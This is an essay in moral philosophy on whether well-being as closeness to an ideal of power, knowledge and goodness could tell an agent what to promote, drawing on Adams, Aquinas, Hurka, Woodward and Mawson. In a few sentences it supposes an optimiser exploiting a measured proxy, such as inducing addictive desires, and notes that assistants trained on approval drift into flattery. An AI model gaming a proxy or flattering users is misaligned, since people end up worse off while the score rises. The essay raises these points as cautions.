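# Well-being as closeness to an ideal of power, knowledge and goodness, and whether it can tell an agent what to promote

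## Theories of well-being and what a usable target requires

Well-being, as philosophers use the word, is what is good for a person. Health is part of it on any sensible account, and pleasure, friendship, knowledge and getting what one wants may be too, but philosophers since Plato have disagreed about which of these count and why. On one approach, people do better the nearer they come to an ideal of having the greatest possible power, knowledge and goodness. This has an obvious appeal for anyone who wants to help someone else, whether a parent, a doctor or the designer of an AI system, because an ideal looks like something to aim at. Whether an agent could actually aim at it is a harder question, and the answer depends first on what "good for" means.

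### What "good for a person" means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness, though we wouldn't call it good for the painting. Moral goodness also differs from what is good for someone. A gift to charity may be morally good and good for the people who receive the money, but whether giving it was good for the donor is an open question. Heathwood's *Welfare* (2010) adds that what is good for someone can differ from what is good overall. Perhaps some people deserve to be badly off, in which case their misfortune makes the world better even though it makes their own lives worse.

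The philosopher Robert Adams uses "excellence" to mean the goodness of what is worth loving or admiring for its own sake. In *Well-being and excellence* he distinguishes it from usefulness and well-being, and he gives it the primary place in his theory, whereas most contemporary ethicists begin with well-being. Anyone who starts from an ideal must explain how excellence relates to well-being. A perfect being would be excellent by definition, but it does not follow that becoming slightly more like one is good for an ordinary person.

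G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that calling something "my own good" can only mean that the thing I get is good, or that my getting it is good, so the words "for me" add nothing. If he was right, then once a person is in an excellent state, there is no further question about whether it benefits them. The usual reply is that Moore's paraphrases are impersonal and leave out what sets well-being apart, which is that it is good for somebody. Thomas Hurka revived the challenge in 2021 and Eden Lin answered it in 2025, so the dispute continues. The theories below all treat being good and being good for someone as distinct.

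### The main theories

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, a pleasure or pain counts for more the longer it lasts and the more intense it is, so a hamburger and an evening with Shakespeare each benefit a woman by exactly as much as she enjoys them. This puts everything on one scale, but it has some odd results. A long enough life of an oyster's faint pleasure would contain more well-being than eighty years of a fulfilling human life. Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user a flawless imitation of whatever life she thought best, would do her as much good as actually living that life.

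Many people would refuse the machine because they want to write a great novel, not just seem to write one. Preference-based theories fit that reaction. They hold that what is good for a person is getting what they want, or what they would want under better conditions. (*AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls them "desire satisfaction theories".) The benefit is the finished novel itself, and a feeling of satisfaction is a further good only if the writer wanted that too. Economists took to the view partly because preferences can be observed in people's choices, while pleasures are private. The standard difficulty is that people want things by mistake. Heathwood imagines someone who wants to drink what is in the glass in front of him because he thinks it is water, but it is sulfuric acid. Most defenders respond by counting only the desires he would have if fully informed and thinking clearly.

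On an objective-list theory, several things are good for a person whether or not they want them. Friendship and knowledge are the usual examples. A woman who learns some chemistry is better off, even if she never wanted the knowledge and takes no pleasure in it. *AI Wellbeing* points out that this seems to allow that something could add to her well-being even if she is completely indifferent to it. Objective-list theories also face the question of what qualifies an item for the list.

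Perfectionists answer that well-being consists in developing and exercising the capacities central to one's nature, so if acquiring knowledge is part of human nature, knowledge is good for human beings. On one reading of Aristotle, the best human life is one of contemplation because the ability to contemplate is central to human nature. Critics doubt that fulfilling one's nature is necessarily a benefit. One can agree that a good specimen of humanity would be virtuous and still deny that this person is doing what is best for herself. Haybron goes further in *Well-Being and Virtue*, arguing that perfectionism about well-being fails even in its best-known, Aristotelian form.

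### Two senses of "ideal"

Like perfectionism, an idealised-standard theory ties well-being to excellence, but it sets a higher standard. On this theory, a life is good for someone to the degree that it approaches a maximally excellent state of power, knowledge and goodness, whether or not any being is in that state. Adams holds part of this view and various perfectionists hold other parts, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole to any one philosopher.

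In the view that well-being is closeness to an ideal, "ideal" means a state to be approached. Preference theorists use the word for the conditions under which they consult a person's preferences, namely full information, clear thinking and a vivid grasp of the options. A person who chooses under these conditions may still choose something humble. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all about the options open to her and develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. If she is informed and free of neurosis, a consistent informed-preference theorist has to accept that counting grass is the best life for her. Measured by closeness to perfect power, knowledge and goodness, that life would rank near the bottom of those she could have led.

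The two senses are easy to confuse because a fully informed chooser would have much of the knowledge that a perfect being has. But in ideal-advisor theories, where a person's good is what such a chooser would want for them as they are, the chooser's knowledge serves to make the advice reliable. Nobody claims that the person advised is better off for resembling the advisor. Resemblance can even be the problem. Heathwood notes that someone's ideal self, with superhuman powers of appreciation, might prefer caviar and experimental music, which the actual person hates.

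The same ambiguity appears in writing about AI. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) discusses Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and had longer to think. The proposal idealises the people whose wishes count and leaves open what they would wish for. In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Tiberius looks for a middle path on which well-being is an ideal rooted in a person's psychology, with what they value at its centre. An idealised-standard theorist cannot appeal to the plausibility of such views without also accepting that well-being depends on what people want or value.

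### Five requirements

Philosophers mostly argue about which theory of well-being is true. Someone who has to act on a theory needs more than that, as developers of language models have begun to find. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that developers train assistants largely on which of two answers human raters prefer. This works for code and instructions, but less well for relationships and hard decisions, where the answer a user likes often differs from the one that serves her. They call on developers to offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for long-term well-being, but decline to commit to any philosophical account of well-being. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, treat human flourishing as a technical target and would combine hedonist, preference-based, objective-list and perfectionist elements instead of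 choosing among them. That may be sensible where the public disagrees, but it leaves a system without instructions when the elements conflict.

For an idealised-standard theory to do better, it has to meet five requirements.

1. It says what the ideal contains. "Power, knowledge and goodness" is only a start: it is unclear whether the knowledge includes the number of grains of sand on a beach, or whether the power includes power over other people. Aristotle's test for an account of the good life applies here too, since the description is incomplete if someone can name a further thing that would make people better off. The failure is easy to picture: an agent with the bare instruction to bring a woman closer to perfection cannot tell whether to teach her calculus or introduce her to her neighbours.

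2. It ranks lives that fall short. Every actual life does, so every choice an agent faces is between imperfect options. Heathwood asks how the knowledge someone gains from a newspaper article compares with the freedom gained each day from a higher speed limit, and reports that some philosophers doubt there is any fact of the matter. The ranking must also reach down to lives of such agony that they are worse for the person than no life at all, and distance from perfection has no obvious mark at that point. Without a ranking, an agent with a flawless portrait of the sage still cannot choose between a drug that dulls a patient's memory and one that leaves her in pain.

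3. It explains why closeness is good for this person. Heathwood describes a man who finds the highest forms of intellectual activity hollow and is much happier doing carpentry and playing softball. Suppose he goes through the motions of studying organic chemistry. He now knows more, and so is nearer to knowing everything, but it is hard to believe that his life has got better for him, and those who love him would hardly urge him to do it. One can insist that it has, since a theory may be élitist and true, but one then owes him a reason. An agent without that reason might improve a specimen of humanity and do nothing for the carpenter.

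4. Someone can estimate the ranking from evidence. This is already difficult for modest goals. Anderson and colleagues observe that the outcomes that matter for well-being arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, and that platforms rarely find out whether a conversation later changed what a user did. They think validated questionnaires could capture several of these outcomes. No such instrument exists for closeness to perfect goodness, and an agent with no evidence about closeness will promote whatever it can count.

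5. It survives pursuit by a capable optimiser. A proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about, may be a fair guide until an agent starts pushing on it. Derek Parfit described a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for more of it every morning, with a free and endless supply. On a theory that simply adds up satisfied desires, the addict gains something every day. Parfit meant this as an objection to a theory, but a system rewarded for the number of desires it satisfies could treat it as a plan. Anderson and colleagues see a milder version in current assistants, where training on approval produces flattery. The failure is that the score climbs while the person gets worse.

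The requirements build on one another, since nobody can measure distance from an undescribed ideal. The rival theories also struggle to meet all five. Hedonists have a single scale but no good way to measure where someone falls on it. Simple preference theorists have plenty of evidence, in the form of choices, and a ready answer for the carpenter, but their target is vulnerable to Parfit's drug case. The idealised standard starts with weaker evidence than either, and its claim to be good for the person still needs an argument.

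### True theories and usable ones

Even so, a theory could fail the requirements about evidence and optimisation and still be true. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, made a parallel point about morality. Critics had attacked act-utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, because it was hard to apply to concrete situations. Bales replied that they had not sufficiently separated an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of consequentialism uses golf as an analogy. The laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers need not calculate forces while planning a shot. Similarly, the test of a stock investment is its total return, but the best way to invest may be to buy an index fund and leave it alone.

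The distinction also applies to well-being. A criterion of the good is whatever makes one life better for someone than another, and a decision procedure is what an agent consults when it acts. Hedonists have long recognized a gap between the two, which they call the paradox of hedonism. A reader who keeps checking how much pleasure she is getting cannot become absorbed in the book, so she gets less. Hedonism might therefore be true but a bad decision procedure. The same may well hold for closeness to perfection, since a man who visits a sick friend in order to get closer to perfect goodness is probably not being a very good friend.

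A criterion that nobody should consult directly can still help people choose between procedures and correct them as they learn more. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that separating criterion from procedure can be problematic when a theory prescribes a procedure dominated by rules but gives rules no role in its criterion of rightness. A more immediate worry about an idealised standard is that closeness to the ideal may leave no observable evidence, in which case it cannot help anyone choose a procedure either. Golfers, by contrast, see where the ball lands, and investors eventually see their returns, so they can tell a good procedure from a bad one. A theory that serves only as a criterion therefore still requires evidence, though the demand is weaker, since evidence in some cases, after the fact, might be enough.

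One could instead choose a definition to suit its intended use. Anna Alexandrova, a Cambridge philosopher quoted in Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being*, thinks that a responsible definition for scientific purposes should be "epistemically accessible, reasonably simple", and fit for the project's goals. She adds that analytic philosophers of well-being think very differently. Her approach seems right for a research project, but it is riskier for an agent that will act on the definition with some force, because being easy to measure is no evidence that a quantity is what matters. Economists made well-being much easier to measure by defining it in terms of preferences, but this left them with the problem that satisfying an addict's preferences may not be good for the addict.

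Even if a theory met every requirement, that would not justify an agent in acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no theory of well-being has direct moral implications by itself, since someone can hold a highly élitist view of what is good for people and also accept a strict liberal ban on interfering with how they live. An agent might be right that the carpenter would be better off learning chemistry and still not be entitled to enroll him in a course. Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to keep the decision about which goals a system pursues for them.

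## Choosing the ideal: a perfect being, a perfected person or a perfected human

How well off Heathwood's carpenter is, a man with no taste for intellectual work, depends on the ideal he is compared with. The ideal could be a perfect being, as theologians describe, a perfected person, who thinks, feels and chooses as well as anything with those capacities can, or a perfected human, an outstanding specimen of the species. Philosophers have defended all three and often move between them. Aristotle, for example, starts from what is characteristic of human beings and ends up recommending the contemplation of a god. But an agent trying to help the carpenter has to choose one ideal, because the choice determines whether he lacks knowledge, inner harmony or hardly anything.

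### Likeness to God

Plato gave the best-known statement of the view that people should try to resemble a perfect being. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates says that a man should escape from earth to heaven, which means "becoming as like God as possible". Shea (2024), in *God and Happiness*, takes this to be Plato's account of supreme happiness. Socrates adds that one becomes like God by becoming just, holy and wise, but he doesn't mention power. Shortly before this, he describes a philosopher who doesn't know the way to the marketplace and hardly notices whether his next-door neighbour is a human being or some other creature. Readers disagree about how seriously Plato meant this portrait. If it shows what likeness to God looks like in practice, a person who pursues that ideal should probably give up ordinary social activities, such as playing on a softball team.

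Theologians in the tradition of Anselm get a longer list by asking what the greatest conceivable being would be like. On Shea's account, the list includes omniscience, omnipotence, perfect goodness and beauty. God is also a person on this conception, with an intellect, a will and the ability to enter into relationships. *Well-Being in the Christian Tradition* points out that Plato's Form of the Good, the impersonal source of goodness in the *Republic*, cannot love anything. This difference affects what an agent should promote, because if the ideal loves, a man devoted to his children is closer to it than a hermit who cares for nobody. It is hard to see why his devotion would bring him closer to a Form.

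However, using this method requires already knowing which attributes are better to have than to lack, because that is how it selects them. Someone unsure whether power over other people is worth having will not find out by contemplating a perfect being, because they will also be unsure whether a perfect being would have it.

Aquinas avoided Plato's disdain for the marketplace by letting each creature approach God in its own way. In the *Summa Theologica* he says that all things desire God in desiring their own perfection, because each perfection is a likeness of the divine being. An oak becomes more like God by flourishing as an oak. According to *Well-Being in the Christian Tradition*, Aquinas holds that human well-being and the perfection of human nature are the same thing.

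Woodward's *Devotion and Well-Being* sets out Aquinas's argument from human perfection to God. On his account, happiness consists in perfection, and people are perfected when their essential faculties attain their proper objects. The proper object of the intellect is truth as such, and the proper object of the will is the good as such. Both can be found only in God, so perfect happiness is a direct intellectual grasp of God's essence. In this argument God is mainly something for the perfected human to know, and only secondarily a pattern to copy. A person might know a great deal about a being without resembling it much.

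Even people who accept the ideal disagree about how much well-being is possible in ordinary life. Augustine and Aquinas both thought perfect well-being was possible only in heaven. But according to *Well-Being in the Christian Tradition*, Augustine held that people without the hope of heaven have only a "false" well-being on earth, while Aquinas would have said they could have some genuine but imperfect well-being. If the carpenter is an atheist, then on Augustine's view there is nothing in his life to promote until he converts, but on Aquinas's view one could start with his health and his friends.

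### Adams on excellence and enjoyment

Robert Adams developed the fullest modern version of the view in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999). In *Precis of Finite and Infinite Goods*, Adams (2002) identifies the excellence of finite things with their resembling or faithfully imaging God. The claim does not extend to usefulness, so a can opener can be useful without resembling God.

Adams applies to "good" a distinction that Hilary Putnam drew for words such as "water". People used "water" competently long before chemists discovered what water was made of. As Chan (2021) explains in *A Platonic kind-based account of goodness*, competent speakers who use "good" grasp a role, which includes being an object of admiration, desire and recognition. Adams argues that the divine nature is the best candidate to fill that role, but he doesn't think that the word "good" means "like God". He believes that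 this God exists, though Chan's own theory is neutral on the point, and whether an ideal has to exist is a separate question.

Adams defines well-being as "a life characterized by enjoyment of the excellent", which is a separate thesis from his account of finite goods as resembling God. Stephen Sullivan, in Internet Infidels' *Review of Finite and Infinite Goods* (2006), also treats the two as separate. When a woman enjoys a Bach concerto, the excellent thing is the concerto. If Adams is right, the concerto resembles God, and she benefits from enjoying it even if she doesn't come to resemble God any more herself. Similarly, a relief worker who becomes more admirable while enjoying less has grown in excellence, but by Adams's formula her well-being may well have fallen.

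Adams holds that closeness to God makes things excellent, but he does not hold that a person's well-being consists in her closeness to God. An idealised-standard theorist can cite him for the first claim but needs a separate argument for the second.

The carpenter's life goes rather well on Adams's theory. He enjoys a well-made table, which is excellent, and a well-turned double play, which is excellent in its way. Chemistry is excellent too, but he doesn't enjoy it. Adams adds that finite people can love only some of the things worth loving, and that to stay sane and focused they need to see some of these as particularly theirs. He understands this as vocation, in which God invites or commands someone to love certain goods. Even without the theology, the carpenter doesn't seem to have failed at anything by leaving chemistry to other people.

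For Adams, a person is a saint because they enlarge the possibilities of human goodness in some positive direction, often a quite one-sided one. He rejects the idea that perfection is freedom from faults, and says that the most attractive saints are typically rough-edged and open to serious criticism. In *Responses*, Adams (2002) stands by his description of Gandhi as a saint while agreeing that Gandhi's treatment of his wife and children deserves severe censure. If he is right about saints, trying to bring someone nearer to the ideal by correcting her flaws one at a time would be a mistake.

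### Which resemblances count

Anything resembles anything else in some respect, so Adams has to say which resemblances to God make a thing excellent. He imagines a squirrel with exactly as many hairs as he has. We would not ordinarily say that the squirrel resembles him in that respect, so he concludes that judgments of resemblance are holistic, meaning that we cannot make them by counting shared properties. He then adds the stronger condition that a finite thing is excellent only if it resembles God in a way that could give God a reason for loving it.

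Mark Murphy, in *God and Moral Law* (2011), finds these qualifications inadequate. In an example that Chan quotes, Murphy imagines catching a rare disease that gives his muscles the taste and texture of chicken-fried steak, makes his skin crisp and causes his pores to ooze a peppery cream. These properties make a steak good, and Adams counts a good meal among the things that image God, but they would do nothing for Murphy. He thinks this is because the standards of excellence for a thing depend partly on its kind. The same problem arises with traits of God. Answering to nobody may not be a defect in God, but it usually is one in a father or a prime minister.

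Murphy also argues against the seemingly simpler option of dropping God and judging everything by the standards of its kind, as followers of Aristotle do. Suppose a lesser god designed a creature to be ignorant and friendless, so that it would be defective if it ever learned something or made a friend. Its ignorance would meet the standards for its kind and still not be admirable. Chan adds an imaginary microbe, similar to Ebola, whose natural function is to destroy other organisms for the sake of destruction. We would judge even an excellent specimen of it to be bad.

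Chan therefore combines the two approaches. An individual is good because its properties meet the standards for its kind and those standards resemble a transcendent good. The standards resemble it in requiring activity and in the ends at which that activity aims. Chan thinks they must also resemble it in a third way but leaves this to future work, so the test is incomplete.

Murphy's point can also be read as filling in Adams's condition instead of replacing it. God would presumably have no reason to love Murphy for being crispy, partly because Murphy is a human being. But not all kinds set a standard for their members. Judith Thomson observed in *Normativity* (2008) that a toaster can be a good toaster, while there is no such thing as being a good pebble. Other kinds, such as thumbscrews, set a standard that has nothing to do with excellence. One could restrict the account to kinds whose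 best members are worth loving or admiring, which would include human beings and exclude thumbscrews. These results are sensible, but a person can reach them only if they can already tell what is worth loving or admiring.

Other critics think that the account excludes too much. If excellence is likeness to God, many finite excellences would seem not to qualify, such as a gymnast's grace, a firefighter's bravery or the goodness of a soup, because God has no body, no needs and nothing to fear. Susan Wolf called the idea "totally baffling" if one takes resemblance literally. Adams concedes that it is not easy to see how a good meal can resemble God. He replies that people use some of the same terms to praise meals and music, and that what the two share may be a likeness to an excellence that largely escapes human understanding. Even if he is right, nobody can set out to increase a resemblance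 that they don't understand.

The exclusions may even apply to the "knowledge and power" part of the ideal. *"Superintelligence" as Caricature* (2026), a paper announced for a conference in November, applies Adams's framework to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's use of "intelligence" for skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. The paper equates this skill with what Aristotle called cleverness, the ability to attain whatever goal one has. It argues that cleverness is an "impure excellence", one that involves a deficiency and so cannot properly be attributed to God. Presumably the deficiency is that only a being with limited power needs to find means to its ends. People who enhance their cleverness would then become caricatures of God, with some features exaggerated at the expense of others. Not everyone will accept this, since planning seems to be a perfectly good thing in a carpenter.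 But it shows that people who agree about God's perfection can disagree about whether making someone better at planning brings him closer to it.

Adams never offered the theory as a guide of this sort. When Wolf objected that the transcendent Good is of little help in discovering what is good, he answered that its main role is not epistemological. He thinks people of different faiths and of none already have practices for recognising good things, and the theory explains the nature of what they recognise. He also does not think the theory yields a ranking of whole lives, and he declines to say whether a saintly life such as Gandhi's is better overall than a more balanced one such as Nehru's.

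### A perfected person

Woodward's theory, which he calls Platonic personalist perfectionism, keeps Aquinas's idea that capacities have proper objects and looks for those objects in human psychology. He begins with three reasons a modern reader might have for rejecting Aquinas. One is that happiness doesn't require anyone to develop their intellect completely, and that aiming so high may mean choosing a life of strain. Woodward answers that perfection belongs to a set of capacities working together. Plato thought that a soul is excellent when its parts support one another, which takes more than each part being excellent. How far a person should develop her intellect then depends partly on how doing so affects her other capacities.

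Another objection is that science has done away with purposes in nature. Woodward replies that mental capacities have standards built into them. Someone who says "it's false, and I believe it" is no longer doing what we call believing, because belief aims at truth. Something similar goes wrong when a person endorses an option that she considers worse in every way, which suggests that intention aims at the good. Woodward also treats appetite as separate from intellect and will, and says that desire aims at satisfaction.

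He concedes the last objection, that there may be no human essence. He doubts that any account of the category "human" is well-behaved, so he uses the category "person" instead. A person, roughly, can freely govern her actions by what she judges good and right, in an open-ended range of situations. That requires capacities to think, to feel and desire, and to form intentions and act on them.

Well-being for human beings then consists in the harmonious use of these capacities. Woodward means that each capacity should be directed at its proper object as fully as possible without undermining another, and that there should be no conflict between the results of different capacities or among the results of a single one. A man who believes that smoking is killing him, longs for a cigarette, and intends both to quit on Friday and to stock up on Saturday violates most of these conditions.

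When the carpenter slogs through organic chemistry, his intellect acquires some truths, but his desires go unsatisfied and he probably judges the work not worth the trouble. Building a staircase also requires knowledge, in this case of wood, and he both enjoys it and thinks it worth doing. So the theory implies that carpentry is better for him, at least until he starts to find chemistry interesting. The theory also applies to Parfit's addict. The addict's appetite gets the drug it aims at, but if he thinks he is wasting his life, his capacities are in conflict.

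Woodward cites Robert Emmons's *The Psychology of Ultimate Concerns*, which reports that persistent conflict among a person's highest-level goals predicts low subjective well-being as well as any other variable does. Goals concerned with relationships also go with higher subjective well-being than goals concerned with power and dominance. Woodward says his theory predicts these findings. They are correlations, however, and subjective well-being here means roughly feeling happy and satisfied. They support the claim that integrated people feel better, which a hedonist could accept while denying that integration is itself a benefit. The finding about relationships and power is also a little awkward for anyone who ranks power first in the ideal.

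One difficulty for the theory is that people can achieve harmony by wanting less and thinking about less. Woodward can reply that people have to develop each capacity as far as they can without harming their other capacities. But quite different lives might satisfy that condition. Suppose a scholar could not enjoy her family more without learning less, and her brother could not learn more without enjoying his family less. We can't use the condition to tell which of them is doing better. Another difficulty is that newborn babies and people with advanced dementia can't govern their actions by what they deem good and right, but their lives can obviously go better or worse.

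A more serious problem is that the proper object of the will is the good, which an account of the ideal was supposed to describe. Woodward's solution is religious. He developed the theory to show that devotion to God is good for people, and he argues that someone who cannot reliably will the good for herself can still will what God wills. Anyone without access to God's will needs another way to determine what the good is.

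### A perfected human

Aristotle tried to derive the ideal from human nature. In the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he notes that a flute-player or a sculptor has a characteristic activity, and that a good one does it well. Eyes, hands and feet have functions too, so he thinks it would be strange if a human being as such had none. He rules out nutrition and growth, which plants share, and perception, which horses and oxen share. That leaves the activity of reason, so he concludes that the human good is rational activity done well, that is, in accordance with virtue, over a complete life.

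At first this seems within the carpenter's reach, since he can be honest and courageous and have good friends. Near the end of the work, however, Aristotle ranks exercising the moral virtues second to what *Well-Being in the Christian Tradition* calls "a god-like sort of intellectual contemplation". On that ranking, the carpenter would be missing the best part of a human life.

The argument seems to rest on what is distinctive of human beings, and many distinctive human activities are not admirable. Bernard Williams pointed out that one could as well tell people to spend their time making fire, despoiling the environment or killing things for fun. Thomas Hurka, in *Perfectionism* (1993), therefore defined human nature instead as the properties that are essential to human beings and that only living things can have. This excludes killing for fun, because someone who never does it is still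 human. It also excludes being identical to oneself, which is essential to everyone but also true of rocks. He argues that this leaves a certain kind of body and the capacity for rational belief and rational action.

This gives him three perfections. Physical perfection is the vigorous functioning of the body's main systems, which athletes have to a high degree. Theoretical perfection is knowledge, and practical perfection is success in carrying out one's aims. Hurka ranks a belief higher if it covers more of the world and if more of the person's other beliefs depend on it, so knowing a law of physics counts for far more than knowing the number of grains of sand on a beach. He ranks aims in the same way. Building a house is one large aim that organises hundreds of smaller ones, down to cutting each joist, so it ranks above a hundred unconnected errands.

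The carpenter has plenty of physical and practical perfection. But knowledge counts for Hurka whether or not one enjoys it, so the chemistry course would improve the carpenter's life in that respect even if it bored him. Hurka can accept this more easily than most, because he presents his theory as an account of what makes a human life good, not of what is good for the person living it. Someone who wants to use it as a theory of well-being has to add the claim that what makes a human life good is also good for the person living it.

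Philip Kitcher's *Essence and Perfection* (1999) argues against the appeal to human nature. Whatever biologists might offer as a human essence, perhaps a certain kind of genetic make-up, gives no guidance on how to live. Rationality looks more promising, but that may be because we already value it. If perfectionists describe human nature without relying on any values, they cannot be sure of getting the right properties. If they use values to select the properties, then human nature isn't what makes the properties valuable. Some human beings also cannot reason at all, so it is doubtful that rationality is essential to being human.

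Dale Dorsey asks why human nature should matter even if one could identify it. In *Three Arguments for Perfectionism* (2010), he considers three arguments for preferring perfectionism to other theories on which well-being doesn't depend only on pleasure or desire, and he rejects them all. If knowledge and achievement are good for people, an objective-list theorist can say so without mentioning human nature.

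Prinzing's *Explanatory perfectionism* argues that perfectionism can explain why the items on a list of goods belong there, which a bare list can't do. Suppose a prestigious journal publishes a philosopher's paper. A hedonist says that this is good for him because it pleases him, a preference theorist because he wanted it, and many objective-list theorists because it is an achievement. None of them explains why being pleasant, wanted or an achievement makes a thing good for someone. On Prinzing's view, the skilful use of the intellect is good for the philosopher because it fulfils his nature, and pleasure would likewise be good for a creature whose nature was simply to have experiences.

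Kitcher's objection is harder to answer in this way. Prinzing admits that human nature is contentious, but thinks arguing about it would at least be a fresh start in a debate that has changed little in a couple of millennia. He believes people are organisms, emotional beings, rational agents and social beings, so health, happiness, the successful pursuit of goals, and close relationships are all good for them. Someone who thinks people are fundamentally valuers could accept the same explanatory theory and conclude that only the fulfilment of their values is good for them.

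The reply therefore makes perfectionism easier to defend but much less informative. Under Hurka's version, the carpenter should look after his heart, learn things and build houses. Prinzing's version is compatible with hedonism, preference theories and objective lists, so the carpenter gets no guidance from it until someone has settled what he fundamentally is.

### Which ideal gives an agent the most to go on

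Hurka's perfected human has the most definite content, because he names three things and explains what it is to have more of each. His theory can also avoid treating knowledge of the number of grains of sand as progress towards the ideal, which a literal standard of omniscience cannot, since an omniscient being knows that number. One could use his theory to draw up a reasonable plan for improving the carpenter.

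An ideal based on Hurka's account of human nature might leave out goodness, because he deliberately excludes moral virtue from that account. A conqueror with a strong constitution, excellent maps and an elaborate campaign that affects millions of people could do well on all three of his perfections. An idealised-standard theory is meant to include goodness as well as power and knowledge, and a perfect being is good by definition. That is probably the best reason for choosing a perfect being, along with the fact that such an ideal does not stop at the limits of the species. However, being told that God is good teaches us very little about what goodness requires.

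Woodward's perfected person falls somewhere in between. The theory doesn't list worthwhile pursuits, but it describes some ways of going wrong that an outsider could sometimes detect, such as false beliefs, frustrated desires and plans that defeat each other. Of the three theories, it also takes the most account of how a capacity fits into the rest of a particular life. It is therefore more useful for checking a plan than for making one. For example, Hurka's list might support enrolling a man in a chemistry course, but Woodward's conditions give a reason not to if he would hate it.

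Someone could therefore take the list from Hurka, the check from Woodward, and a requirement of moral goodness from the perfect-being tradition. But I see no way to derive that combination from any one of the three ideals. Whoever combines them is relying on ordinary judgments about what is worth having, much as Adams thinks people already do.

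## Checking that the ideal is coherent and need not exist

A perfect being would have the greatest possible power, knowledge and goodness together, and it is not obvious that such a being is possible. Atheists think that none exists, even if one could. A theologian who claims that God exists has to answer both objections, but someone who only wants a standard for comparing lives does not need to answer both. For example, a woman who wants a house that is both the largest and the cheapest in town will probably never find it, but she can still turn down a house that is smaller and more expensive than the one next door.

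### Power and the inability to do wrong

The best-known conflict is between power and goodness. Theologians traditionally hold that a perfect being could never do wrong. But most people can tell a lie, so they seem able to do something that an omnipotent being can't. Wes Morriston made this into a dilemma, which Mawson (2005) tries to resolve in *Freedom, human and divine*. If the ability to choose evil is a real power, an omnipotent being must have it, and could do wrong. If it is only a liability, like the ability to trip over, the freedom to choose between good and evil is bad to have. Theists who say that God permits evil for the sake of that freedom can hardly accept this.

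Mawson replies that an ability is a power only if it is good to have, and that the same ability can be a power for one being and a liability for another. For example, he can accidentally ruin the dinner when he helps his wife cook, and he would be a more powerful chef without that ability. Human beings sometimes reasonably believe that they can't get what they want without doing wrong, so it is good for them to be able to do wrong. An omnipotent and omniscient being knows that it can always get what it wants by permissible means. Since nobody wants to do wrong for its own sake, Mawson says, such a being could never want to do wrong.

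The claim about motives is doubtful. Augustine's account of stealing pears he didn't want, for the pleasure of doing something forbidden, looks like a counterexample. Mawson also assumes that a perfect being always has most reason to do what is morally best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfect Goodness* calls this controversial, since some philosophers deny that there must be any reason to do what morality requires. A related worry, that a being who can't do wrong deserves no credit for doing right, has a better answer. Aquinas thought that people in heaven cannot sin because they see no point in it and nothing interferes with their wills. Similarly, a mother who could not bring herself to sell her child is no less good for that.

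Morriston suggests that the best combination of attributes might leave out omnipotence. Mawson answers that nobody can work out what the greatest power includes without asking which abilities are good to have. That seems right, since learning to pick pockets doesn't obviously bring the carpenter closer to perfect power. But it means an agent can't measure his power before he considers values.

Mawson also imagines that a friend has gone on holiday and left you to open her letters. Two universities offer her jobs, and so does the agency that inspects universities. You know that she ought not to work for the agency and would be unhappy there. If you keep quiet about its letter, she will take one of the university jobs and never find out. Mawson thinks most people will see at least some reason to tell her, because being able to make this mistake is good for her. Hiding the letter would make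 her more like God in one respect, since she could not choose wrongly, but it would leave her with less power. An agent that tried to give people the features of a perfect being one at a time might well hide the letter.

If Mawson's reply fails, a theologian can fall back on the best possible combination of attributes. Yujin Nagasawa, for example, argues in *Maximal God* (2017) that a perfect being need not be omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly good. This is less help to someone building a standard, because to find the best combination they would have to decide how much power is worth giving up for how much goodness. They wanted the ideal partly to settle such questions.

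They could instead keep the impossible ideal and use it only when a gain in one part doesn't come with a loss in another. A woman who learns first aid gains some knowledge and some power and is no less good, so she has moved closer to the ideal even if nothing could reach it. This requires only that people can be ranked on each dimension separately. This approach doesn't help with a promotion that would give her more influence and make her more ruthless. But that difficulty would remain even if perfect power and perfect goodness were compatible, because the promotion offers her neither.

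### Perfections without a maximum

Another worry is that some good qualities have no greatest degree. Knowledge seems to have one, knowing every truth, and power might too, being able to do whatever is possible. But Almeida (2008), in *The Metaphysics of Perfect Beings*, warns against relying on intuition here. He says that, for all we can tell by reflection, there could be no farthest-sighted being, just as there is no greatest whole number.

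Goodness is the hardest case. Suppose that for every world God could create, there is a better one he could have created instead. Then he could always have done better, so it seems that he can't be perfectly good. Leibniz accepted this reasoning and concluded that, since God exists, there must be a best possible world. William Rowe used it to argue that God doesn't exist. Almeida imagines an omnipotent and perfectly rational agent called Thor, who can either create the world on offer or exchange it for the next better one. If Thor goes on exchanging worlds forever, he never creates any. Almeida concludes that even a perfectly rational agent isn't always required to take the better option.

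The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reply, that a choice can be faultless even if its result could have been better. God would know that he could never decide by comparing the worlds' value, which gives him a reason to choose on some other basis. If so, perfect goodness consists in responding properly to reasons, and it can have a maximum even if the value of worlds does not.

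The lack of a maximum is less of a problem for a standard. Stephen Grover points out against Leibniz that a good world would be better than no world, even if there were no best one. Similarly, one tree can be taller than another although there is no greatest possible height. The lack of an upper limit on kindness would not stop us from judging one person kinder than another.

But if there is no maximum, lives may not be better *because* they are closer to an ideal, even where their order stays the same. The encyclopedia considers the possibility that morality is purely comparative, ranking one character or action above another without describing a best. We would then already have the ranking, and it would be odd to explain it by saying that the kinder person is closer to perfect kindness. It would also be unclear what "closer" meant, since there would be no end point.

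### What the concept leaves open

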